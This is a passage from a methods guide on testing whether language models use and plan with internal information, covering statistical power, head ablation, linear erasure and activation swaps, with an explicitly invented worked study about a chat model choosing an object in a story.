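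At the usual 5% significance level, a test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, only if its standard error is at most about δ/2.8. If a story normally contains the expected object 80% of the time, detecting a change of 5 percentage points with 80% power takes about 1,000 stories with the intervention and 1,000 without it.

A non-significant difference is still not a demonstration that the effect is small. For that, the experimenter should decide beforehand what size of effect would matter and test whether the data exclude it in both directions. With an estimated difference d, the smallest bound the data support at the 5% level is

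|d| + 1.645 × standard error

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports this smallest bound instead of choosing one in advance. With over 11,000 pairs of trials, even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant, so testing whether the effect differed from zero would have been pointless. Reporting the bound is good practice, but it can't replace deciding beforehand what counts as negligible.

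Finally, the experimenter has to remove the copies together. Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead measures how the other heads' importance changes once the three main heads are removed. This method scored 0.941 at ranking the eight known backups above other heads, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.5 for chance.

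Removing everything doesn't solve the problem, though. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in this model lowered its preference for the right name by 3.68, less than the drop from ablating only the 26 heads known to do the task. When one state holds copies along several directions, *Refit the Probe* removes them step by step and compares the result with a random control, as in amnesic probing.

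Even after all these checks, calling the information "unused" is usually too strong. The model may use it at a step that the removal missed, as in the bracket network of Sharma and colleagues. It is safer to state the operation, where it was applied and the upper bound on its effect, for example, "Erasing this information at the last prompt token changed the outcome by less than 5 percentage points."

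### An invented study from start to finish

The following study and all its numbers are invented. A chat model receives an opening sentence about a child's walk, then the same instruction in every prompt: "Write five more sentences, and name the thing the child finds only in the last one." The experimenter samples ten stories per prompt and keeps 2,000 prompts whose most common object is a key, a coin, a shell or a feather, with 500 for each object. Each setting, such as a harbour or a forest, leads equally often to each object, so a representation of the setting alone can't predict the object. The experimenter uses half of the prompts to fit probes and directions, and the other half for testing.

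Before starting, the experimenter decides that changes below 5 percentage points are negligible. The model chooses a prompt's most common object in 80% of samples, so no probe can be expected to do better than 80%.

A linear probe at the last prompt token predicts the object in 68% of test stories. Accuracy is 25% with shuffled labels, 45% when predicting from the opening sentence's text, and 31% when predicting from the reply's first word. The activations therefore contain information about the object beyond what the opening sentence or the reply's first word provides.

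The experimenter then intervenes, either at the last prompt token or at all tokens of the instruction. For removal, they apply a linear eraser at every layer. For swaps, they use a donor prompt with a different usual object and force the response to start with the recipient prompt's usual first word.

| Intervention | Outcome measured | No intervention (%) | Last token (%) | All instruction tokens (%) |
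|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the object | Usual object | 80 | 79 | 50 |
| Erase verb tense, as a control | Usual object | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| Swap in the donor's states | Donor's object | 7 | 22 | 61 |
| Swap in states from a same-object donor | Usual object | 80 | 79 | 78 |
| Add noise of the same size as the swap | Donor's object | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The tests disagree at the last token. Erasing the object there lowers the rate by 1 point, and the 90% interval, from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 2, lies within the 5-point limit. The erasure test can detect an effect, because the same erasure lowers the rate from 96% to 41% on control prompts that end with the object's name. Yet swapping in the donor's state at the last token triples the rate of the donor's object.

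The last column confirms that this is the two-copy pattern. When the experimenter erases the object from all the instruction's tokens, the rate falls to 50%, close to what a reader could get by guessing from the opening sentence. The null result for the last token was sound, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model doesn't use the information about the object at that token.

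Swapping all the instruction's tokens gives a mediated share of (61 − 7)/(80 − 7), or 74%. Swapping only the three directions that the eraser removes produces the donor's object in 49% of stories, a mediated share of 58%. Steering these tokens towards "shell" by the ordinary gap between shell stories and the rest raises the proportion of shell stories from 25% to 55%. A random push gives 26%, and a push along the tense direction gives 27%. The swaps and the steering both show that the model uses the information on ordinary prompts.

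To test for a plan in the stricter sense, the experimenter gives the unmodified model only the four sentences before the object is named, without the prompt or the intervention, and has it supply the object. Given sentences from ordinary stories, the model supplies the usual object 46% of the time and each of the others 18%, so the test can detect sentences that fit their ending. Given sentences from stories written after the full swap, it supplies the donor's object 19% of the time. This is 1 point above the 18% rate, with a 90% interval from −2 to 4, again within the limit.

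The verdict reads, "On these prompts, the model uses information spread over the instruction's tokens to choose an object that it names five sentences later. When we replaced that information, the fit between the preceding sentences and the new object changed by less than 5 percentage points. This is forward planning, and we found no evidence of backward planning."
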